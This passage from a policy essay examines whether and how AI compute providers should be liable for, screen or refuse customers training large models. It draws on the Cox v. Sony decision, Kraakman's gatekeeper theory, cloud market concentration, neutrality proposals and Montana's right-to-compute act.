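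Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million American subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony Music and other copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service until the subscriber replied or called, and after 13 notices it could end the contract. During the period, it cut off 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

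An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew would infringe again. On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, holding that a company contributes to a customer's infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways: by showing that the company induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its service as a way to copy music, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

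This is a copyright case, but its reasoning helps compute providers about as much as carriers. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, excused Cox because it was "merely providing a service to the general public" that has many lawful uses, not because it transmits data without changing it. One of his main precedents concerned Sony's Betamax video recorder, which did the copying itself in the customer's home. And if the Sixth Circuit was right about broadband, Cox isn't a common carrier for its internet service. A provider whose chips process a developer's text can therefore rely on the decision without claiming to be like a telephone company.

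The decision would apply most directly to disputes over training data. If the developer in the 145-day run had included pirated books in its 70 terabytes, authors who sued the provider for contributing to the infringement would have to show that it had encouraged the piracy or designed its cluster for it. General-purpose chips have obvious lawful uses, so the authors would probably lose. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies and online shops over their users' infringement as well.

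Cox's business, however, differs from a compute provider's in two ways. Thomas observed that internet providers know little about how customers use their connections and can't directly control that use. A compute provider also knows little about its customer's purposes, but it can stop the training run. A 145-day contract for 20,000 chips is also not much like a service to the general public. Neither difference is part of Thomas's test, which covers only encouragement and tailoring, but a judge outside copyright law would be free to weigh them.

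Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too generous to providers. She pointed out that the rule would let an internet provider safely sell a connection to a customer who said another company had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court may treat someone as intending a result he knows is substantially certain to follow. For example, a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be liable even if he doesn't want anyone to be shot.

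Sotomayor excused Cox on a narrower ground, which she called an "informational gap". A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the password. A provider that has checked the owners and bank account of its only customer knows who that customer is, but doesn't know what the model will be able to do or whom it will harm. On her approach, a provider that learned those things and carried on could be liable.

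Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that for over fifty years appeals courts had used a test closer to hers, which made people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. He adds that the decision did not settle vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies to someone who can supervise the wrongdoer and profits directly from the wrong, even without knowing about it. An example is the owner of a dance hall where the band plays songs without permission. This doctrine matters for providers that own part of a developer.

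### Duties without blame

All these cases are about whether a supplier deserves blame for a customer's wrong. A lawmaker can instead give a duty to whichever company is well placed to prevent the wrong, even if that company is blameless. For example, the law can require shops to check the age of people buying alcohol without treating the shops as accomplices to underage drinking.

The law professor Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when it makes sense to hold people responsible for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly benefit from. He was thinking of professionals such as the lawyers and accountants whose help a fraudulent company needs. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions and applies them to internet companies. Whether these conditions hold for a compute provider depends on what the law requires it to do.

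| Kraakman's condition | Checking who the customer is | Judging what the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter it | Met for a sham company that will vanish | Met for a developer too poor to pay for the harm |
| The gatekeeper has too little private reason to act | Partly met, since a provider checks that it will get paid | Met |
| The gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather go elsewhere | Met only if other large providers check too | Not met, because the provider can't see the model's abilities |
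| The gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost | Met, since a $50,000 inquiry is tiny beside a $200 million contract | Not met without reading private data |

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, and he distinguished three roles. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches over a client in a long and close relationship. A provider acts as a whistleblower when it reports a very large training run to a regulator, and as a bouncer when it refuses customers that hide their owners. An ordinary provider can't act as a chaperone, because it doesn't read the developer's code and has no expertise in the dangers of models.

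The law professor Guido Calabresi proposed a simpler rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970): put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Lichtman and Posner's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004) applies similar reasoning to computer viruses. It argues that internet providers should bear some responsibility for stopping viruses and helping to identify who wrote them, because providers control the gateway through which viruses spread.

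Calabresi's rule divides responsibility for preventing the attack on the hospital among the developer, the hospital and the provider. The developer can most cheaply test the model and guard its own copies, and the hospital can most cheaply install its software updates. The provider can most cheaply find out who is renting 20,000 chips, because it has to negotiate with that customer anyway. None of them can prevent the whole harm most cheaply, so the rule doesn't support making the provider pay for all of it.

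There is a good economic argument for going further, and it concerns wrongdoers who can't pay. Imagine that the developer has assets of $300 million and that its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage, a chance that tests costing $2 million would remove. The tests are worth having, because they prevent an expected loss of $10 million:

$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million

But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is much smaller:

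$300 million × 1/1,000 = $300,000

A developer that considers only its own finances skips the tests, but a rich provider that would have to pay for the damage would insist on them before signing the contract.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, make this kind of case for holding companies such as Amazon and Facebook liable. Many people who misuse those platforms could never pay for the harm they do, and much of that harm falls on outsiders whom the platforms have no commercial reason to protect. The usual objection is that liability would discourage innovation. Spier and Van Loo reply that platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm.

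That reply is less convincing for compute providers. Amazon can read complaints about a motorcycle helmet and remove it from its shop, but a compute provider's monitoring can't distinguish a model that writes attack code from one that writes poetry. If the provider were liable for everything its customers' models did, it would have to charge every developer for a risk it couldn't measure, or refuse smaller developers. Lawmakers could get much of the same benefit by requiring developers to carry insurance for training runs above a certain size and requiring providers to see the certificate. Insurers would then have a reason to demand the tests, and a provider could check the certificate in an hour.

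### If another supplier would step in

A provider with doubts about a customer may think refusing is pointless because the developer will rent the same chips from somebody else. Direct Sales could have made the same argument, since doctors could order narcotics from more than 1,350 other wholesalers in the United States. The justices mentioned that number only to show how suspicious the company's trade was, because about 27 percent of the 204 doctors convicted of drug offences were its customers despite having so many other wholesalers to choose from.

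When the law assigns blame, it is right to ignore the excuse that another supplier would have made the sale. A getaway driver is still guilty if another driver would have taken the job. If the excuse worked for one supplier, it would work for all of them, and a developer with a plainly criminal plan could get its chips without any supplier having done wrong.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, a chemist who needs work. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. A person who counts only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer came too easily and left out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, not just for how things turn out.

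A compute provider's situation is more like George's than the getaway driver's. A careful provider that keeps a doubtful customer can record the customer's activity and stop the run if evidence of misuse appears. If it turns the customer away, the customer may go to a company that keeps no records. This is a reason to stay involved, but only for a provider that uses its control. Cox ended only 32 contracts after 163,148 notices, although it said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement that the notices identified.

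Whether another supplier would step in also matters for how much a refusal achieves. Take six companies that could each supply the 145-day run, and let the first one refuse. If each of the other five has an even chance of refusing too, and they decide separately, the chance that the developer finds nobody is:

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3 percent

If a shared rule raises each company's chance of refusing to 90 percent, the figure becomes:

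0.9^5 = 0.59, or 59 percent

Refusal therefore works much better when it is a rule for every large provider than when one company refuses on principle. The FCC's robocall bans work this way, since every other company on the network has to stop taking the banned company's calls. A report to a regulator, by contrast, remains useful even if the developer moves to another provider, because the regulator can ask the new provider about that developer.

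### The 145-day run in four versions

In each version below, the developer trains its model on the managed cluster and a criminal gang later uses the model to break into the hospital's computers.

Suppose the provider sees no warning signs. The developer gives its real name and owners, pays on time and says it is building a general assistant, and nothing contradicts it. The hospital has no good claim against the provider. Under *Taamneh*, a provider of a routine service on ordinary terms isn't an accomplice, and if the hospital sued for carelessness instead, it would have to explain what a careful provider would have noticed. A screening duty would still apply, because it is meant to create records before anyone suspects anything. The provider would verify the developer's owners, send one report to the regulator and record when the two-terabyte file left its storage. A provider that failed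 to do this should pay a fixed penalty, not the hospital's losses. A refusal duty would require nothing unless the developer declined to identify itself.

**A government warning.** On day 60 a federal agency writes that one of the developer's owners works for a gang that extorts money from hospitals. The provider now knows something specific about its only customer on this cluster, so it can't rely on the informational gap Sotomayor described. But it knows only of a risk, not a near certainty, so it would probably not be an accomplice if it let the run continue on the agreed terms. A hospital could argue much more plausibly than before that the provider had been careless. The answer would change if the provider behaved like Direct Sales, for example by advising the developer to split its contract to stay below a reporting limit.

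The provider couldn't protect itself by leaving the agency's evidence unopened. In a 2011 patent case that Ochoa describes, the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equal to knowledge. A company was wilfully blind if it believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

A screening duty would require the provider to check its records and answer the agency by a deadline. The agency should specify in its letter whether the provider may also question the developer, since questioning could prompt the developer to copy its latest checkpoint elsewhere. The provider should have a duty to refuse service only after a formal order, rather than a letter of concern. It would then freeze the run, with the same protection from lawsuits that telephone companies have when they cut off a gambling line. A week's freeze would cost about $10 million, so an official should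 have to sign for it.

**The provider's engineers help design the run.** Suppose the provider lends the developer two engineers. If they only make the training code run faster, the provider's responsibility changes little, because faster code is equally useful for any purpose. But they might instead advise the developer to add a large collection of attack code to the training text so that the model becomes better at breaking into networks. That advice is tailored to one customer, unlike the routine, identical service that protected the companies in *Taamneh*. If the engineers knew that the developer meant to sell the model to criminals, the provider could well be liable as an accomplice, since courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company.

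If the engineers honestly believed that the model would help security teams, the provider would lack the intent that aiding and abetting requires. It could still be liable for careless advice, as a laboratory can be for a badly run study. Under *Cox*, the provider would not be liable merely for adapting its cluster to this customer, because the cluster would be tailored to training rather than to crime.

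This is the only version in which the provider could act as Kraakman's chaperone, because its staff see the plans. A screening duty should cover what they see while working, and the provider should record their advice and give them someone outside the sales team to report concerns to. A refusal duty can also be more precise here, because the provider can withdraw the engineers, or forbid them to work on the attack code, without shutting off the chips. But lawmakers should be careful not to punish providers merely for what their staff know, or providers will tell their engineers to look at as little as possible.

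The provider holds 12 percent of the developer's shares, without votes. Company law generally protects shareholders from paying for a company's wrongs beyond what they invested, so the hospital would argue vicarious liability instead. That requires the ability to supervise and a direct profit from the wrong. The provider can switch off the run, so it has some ability to supervise the training. But if the gang stole the model, the provider made nothing from the attack and probably lost money when the news reached investors.

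The hospital's case would be stronger if the developer had rented the model to the gang, because the provider would then profit both from renting out computation and from owning part of the developer. Even so, the profit might not be direct enough for vicarious liability. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Similarly, most of a developer's income comes from lawful customers. The phrase in *Direct Sales* about a stake in the venture doesn't help the hospital either, because the wholesaler in that case knew its profits depended on crime, and an investor in an ordinary AI company has no such knowledge.

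Ownership affects the other two duties more, because it weakens the provider's private reasons to act. If the developer is worth $50 billion, the provider's stake is worth $6 billion. A report or stoppage that cut the developer's value by 5 percent would cost the provider $300 million, more than the price of the run. As part of screening, the provider should therefore tell the regulator about its stake, and the regulator should check the developer's account of itself instead of relying on the provider's opinion. Under a refusal duty, an official with no financial stake in the developer should make the decision, and the provider should carry it out.

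## What would be lost if compute providers chose their customers?

Every rule that makes a compute provider responsible for what its customers do also gives it a reason to turn some of them away. This is the basis of the best argument for treating providers like carriers, and it doesn't depend on whether a training run resembles a telephone call. A carrier has to serve everybody, so nobody needs its approval to speak. If a few companies could decide who may rent 20,000 chips, anyone who wanted to build a large AI model would need their approval.

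### How many sellers there are

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Their combined 61 percent is slightly below the 63 percent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported for a year earlier. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba followed with 4 percent each. SpaceX (3 percent) and Anthropic (2 percent), which both develop AI models, entered the top ten for the first time.

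Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The three largest cloud providers contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293, and the smaller companies add about 65, for a total of roughly 1,360. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. By that measure, a business that wants ordinary cloud services has a fair amount of choice.

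A developer that wants 20,000 closely linked AI chips has few providers to choose from. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Meta uses most of its chips itself, so it is not much of an alternative supplier. Companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX now rent out large clusters too, but a developer that three or four providers had refused would have few others to ask.

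### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Concentration matters more when providers have a stake in what their customers build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the five leading developers. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to companies that own large numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Anthropic's suppliers include Google and SpaceX, which make competing models, and Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own models.

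Large providers have favoured some customers over others, though nobody has shown that one used safety as a pretext to refuse a rival's training run. Ramzanali cites a January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. It found that big cloud companies gave better prices to business partners, especially the AI developers they had invested in, and that one cloud company had put a startup behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips. Amazon also reportedly made WarnerMedia extend its cloud contract before it would allow the HBO Max app on Amazon's television devices.

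Refusals do happen further up the supply chain. In 2025 Anthropic cut back the access of Windsurf, a coding application built partly on its models, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic also had a coding product that competed with Windsurf. The dispute was about access to finished models, but Ramzanali argues that any company that supplies startups with infrastructure and also competes with them faces the same conflict.

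A power to refuse on safety grounds would make favouritism harder to detect. Suppose the provider in the 145-day example also sells its own model. It could freeze the developer's run over a "credible concern", keep the evidence confidential and lift the freeze after two weeks. The developer would lose about $20 million in idle chips, and perhaps its lead, and outsiders could not tell whether the provider's concern was sincere. A provider that owns shares in one developer would also be tempted to be lenient with that developer and strict with its competitors.

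Defenders of provider discretion can point out that a provider would lose money and reputation by refusing a customer like Anthropic. Anthropic spreads its work over several suppliers and could take a great deal of business elsewhere. The startup that lost its place in the queue did not have that leverage.

### What neutrality would require

Several writers have concluded that cloud companies should follow rules like those for carriers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued for rules that would require equal treatment of customers, ban cloud companies from owning competing businesses, and require technical compatibility between providers. Ramzanali turned all three into a draft federal bill a year later. The essay in Tech Policy Press proposes starting with the states, whose public utility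 commissions already supervise electricity companies.

| Proposal | What the provider would have to do | Effect on the 145-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (Ramzanali) | Give similar customers the same access, price and quality for "lawful and reasonable use", and publish its policy on refusals | The provider could not refuse the developer for being a rival |
| Structural separation (Ramzanali) | Own no business that makes AI models, AI applications or online software | The provider would have no model of its own to protect |
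| Portability and compatibility (Ramzanali) | Let customers take their data out free of charge, and use open standards | The developer could move a checkpoint to another provider more easily |
| Utility regulation (Tech Policy Press) | Accept state oversight of pricing, equal treatment and compatibility | A state commission could enforce equal treatment |

Separation is the most drastic of these. One precedent is the 1906 law that stopped American railways from hauling coal they had mined themselves, since a railway with its own mines had reason to delay competitors' coal. Ramzanali's draft would give companies twelve months to comply, and because it also covers a provider's owners, Alphabet could not keep both Google Cloud and the Gemini models. The draft treats a 25 percent stake as control. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is well below that, but the draft also forbids any interest that brings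 access to a developer's competitively sensitive information, and Amazon might get such access through the two companies' joint work on chips.

A neutrality rule is milder, but it would be awkward to apply to very large training runs. The draft forbids discrimination among "similarly situated" customers, and few customers are in a similar situation to one that has agreed to spend $100 billion over ten years. The draft would also ban discounts for committed spending. Those commitments help providers pay for new data centres, so the ban might slow construction. Requiring providers to publish the discounts would deal with most of the secrecy that Ramzanali objects to.

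Scarcity causes another difficulty. American oil pipelines are common carriers, and when customers ask for more capacity than a pipeline has, the operator usually gives each of them a share. Splitting capacity this way works badly for training. If two developers each need 20,000 chips for 145 days and the provider gives each of them half, both finish on day 290. If the provider serves them in order, the first finishes on day 145 and the second still finishes on day 290. Morse's rule of first come, first served suits a training cluster better, although a customer with a ten-year reservation could then hold up everyone behind it. Regulators generally expect pipelines to keep about a tenth of their capacity for shippers without long contracts, and a large compute provider could do the same.

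Providers required to treat customers equally could still screen them, as telephone companies must. Ramzanali's bill includes both duties and would make the Commerce Department finish its 2024 rule on identifying foreign cloud customers. He would drop the part on reporting large training runs, citing civil society groups that called it impossible to administer and unrelated to proven risks. Those objections have weakened. In his 2026 testimony, Ramzanali described the Hugging Face break-in as a serious escalation and asked for compulsory government testing of models before release. A report triggered by the size of a reservation would also be easy to administer, since the provider would only have to check its own contract.

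A provider can screen customers and remain neutral as long as the screening rules are public and also apply to the provider's own training runs. Public rules let a refused developer check whether the provider followed them. If the rules covered only customers, Google would have to report Anthropic's training runs to a regulator but not its own.

### Mistaken refusals

Screening laws can lead to wrongful refusals even when nobody acts in bad faith. Banks risk heavy penalties for serving money launderers and earn little from small accounts, so some drop whole categories of customer. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried money from Somalis abroad to their families at home, and it needed a High Court injunction to keep its account open while it challenged the decision.

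Providers that were liable for their customers' models would reason in the same way. Suppose a university laboratory wants a $1 million contract, on which the provider would earn $200,000. The provider can't tell what the model will be able to do, but it guesses that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of having to pay $5 billion:

$5 billion × 1/10,000 = $500,000

The contract loses money on average, so the provider declines it, even though it estimates that 9,999 out of 10,000 such customers are harmless. It would accept the same risk if it earned $40 million on a $200 million run. Liability would therefore push out universities and small companies first and keep the customers that can afford the largest models.

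Some of the refused work would be safety research. O'Brien's team, for example, had to train models on unfiltered text as well to test its filtering. A nervous provider might have noticed only that the team wanted to train a model on dangerous biology, and refused.

Letting a network's owner decide what people may attach to it can also hold back invention. AT&T fought for decades to keep other companies' equipment off its telephone lines, saying it was protecting the network, much as a compute provider might say it was protecting the public. The FCC ended that in 1968 with its *Carterfone* decision, which Ramzanali says is widely credited with opening the way for the fax machine and the modem.

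Customers find refusals hard to appeal. Amazon, for example, stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, because it believed Parler could not "effectively identify and remove" posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler stayed offline for more than a month until it found another host.

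Tech Policy Press argues that such cases show private companies should not make these decisions alone. It also points out that Google and Amazon stopped the messaging app Signal from disguising its traffic, a technique that had helped people in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates get around censorship. Microsoft used a similar power when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's services. Many people who condemn one of these decisions approve of another, and nobody elected the managers who made them. Deciding who may build AI would be a bigger responsibility than any of these decisions.

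The objection is strong against a provider that judges which models or customers are good for the world, but weak against one that refuses a customer for not paying, concealing its owners or attacking other users of the cluster, because a court can check those facts. A sensible law could let providers refuse on such grounds, require them to publish those grounds, and leave disputed judgements about danger to a public authority. The gambling statute already works like this for telephone companies.

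### When the government does the refusing

If officials made the decision instead, they could abuse it too. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and a government could use a similar letter against a developer whose owners had criticised it. An agency should therefore need a court order to freeze a training run for more than a few days.

Some Americans want stronger protection because they believe restricting computers restricts speech. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about the press in 1983, when it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The justices also objected that only a few large newspapers paid the tax, since it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink a year. A developer could argue that chips are to a language model what paper and ink are to a newspaper, and that a rule for only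 the largest training runs has the same flaw as the tax. The analogy is imperfect because the tax singled out the press, while a rule about training runs would apply whether the model wrote essays or designed proteins. Still, the 1983 ruling makes a special charge on large runs riskier in court than a requirement to report them.

Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's "right to compute" bill on 17 April 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reported that no other state had enacted such a right before. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored"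 to a compelling interest, which the act defines as an interest of the highest order that no less restrictive means could achieve. The act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres.

Suppose the city of Billings required developers to get a permit before any training run above 10^26 operations. Under Montana's act, the city would have to prove that no milder rule would be enough, and it would probably lose because a reporting requirement might be. It is less clear whether the act would block a reporting requirement, because a developer that has to file a report can still use its computers as it likes. The act doesn't affect federal law, so export controls still apply in Montana. Its limits on the state itself are weaker than they look, because a legislature can override an ordinary statute with a later one.

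The act also doesn't stop private companies from turning customers away, so Amazon could refuse every developer in Montana without breaking it. The act might even obstruct neutrality rules, because a provider could argue that a state order to serve everyone restricts its use of its own machines. Supporters of utility regulation mainly fear companies, while supporters of a right to compute mainly fear governments. Each group's remedy would do little about the other's concern, and the two remedies might conflict in court. The act also doesn't help settle whether renting computation is like carrying messages, because its definition of computing resources covers both transmission and processing.

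Montana's right-to-compute act may still be the only one in force. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five similar proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most of them follow a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. Gizmodo reported that Idaho's version failed in committee. One of New Hampshire's two proposals reached votes in both chambers in 2026 but ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

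Supporters and critics disagree about whom these bills serve. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* warns that many of the more than 100 state AI laws enacted in 2025 endanger free expression and property rights. Gizmodo notes that the bills are appearing as some of the world's largest companies race to build data centres, and those companies would benefit if cities found it harder to regulate them.

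### Rules for only the largest runs

Most of the losses described so far shrink if duties apply only to very large training runs. Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading developers. A university laboratory with a $1 million contract would never come near a threshold that takes $200 million to reach, so it would have no form to fill in and its provider would have no reason to worry about it. The leading developers' share of computing power may grow a great deal within a few years, but there would still be few of them.

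But providers compete most directly with the customers above the threshold, so a high threshold protects small customers without reducing conflicts of interest. It could make those conflicts worse if the duty applied only to rented computers. Of the five developers that Epoch AI compared, such a rule would mainly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, while the other three could do most of their training on their parent companies' chips without telling anyone. A duty based on the size of the training run, regardless of who owns the computers, would treat all five alike.

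### Customers who go elsewhere

Opponents of provider duties also argue that strict rules will drive customers to providers with looser rules, perhaps abroad, where no American regulator can see what the customers are doing. Some of these alternatives already exist. Alibaba has 4 percent of the world market, and Haranas lists six other Chinese companies with about 1 percent each.

A training run is easier to move to another provider than most other work. Ramzanali describes how customers get stuck with one provider because leaving would mean retraining staff, rewriting software and paying fees to take their data out. This is a serious problem for a hospital that uses dozens of a provider's services. The developer in the 145-day example uses few of them, and its 70 terabytes of text would cross a ten-gigabit link in less than 16 hours. Rules that made switching easier for the hospital would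 also help a developer that wanted to avoid a provider's questions.

A developer's choice of where to train is limited by who owns the chips. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that covered all of those companies would leave few places with 20,000 suitable chips to spare. The United States can also regulate American chips in other countries, but its November 2026 rule would not apply to a developer from Toronto that moved its training run to Malaysia. Stopping that developer would require cooperation between governments.

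Whether customers leave depends on how much the duty costs them. A $50,000 identity check adds 0.025 percent to the price of a $200 million run, and no honest developer would move to another continent to avoid it. A week's freeze costs about 5 percent, so an honest developer might well avoid a country where officials could order one on slight evidence. The risk of customers leaving is therefore a good reason to make freezes rare and quick to challenge, but not to do without identity checks.

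A provider also learns something when a developer gives up a reservation for 20,000 chips as soon as the provider asks who owns the company. American banks must report attempted suspicious transactions as well as completed ones, and a provider could report an abandoned reservation in the same way.
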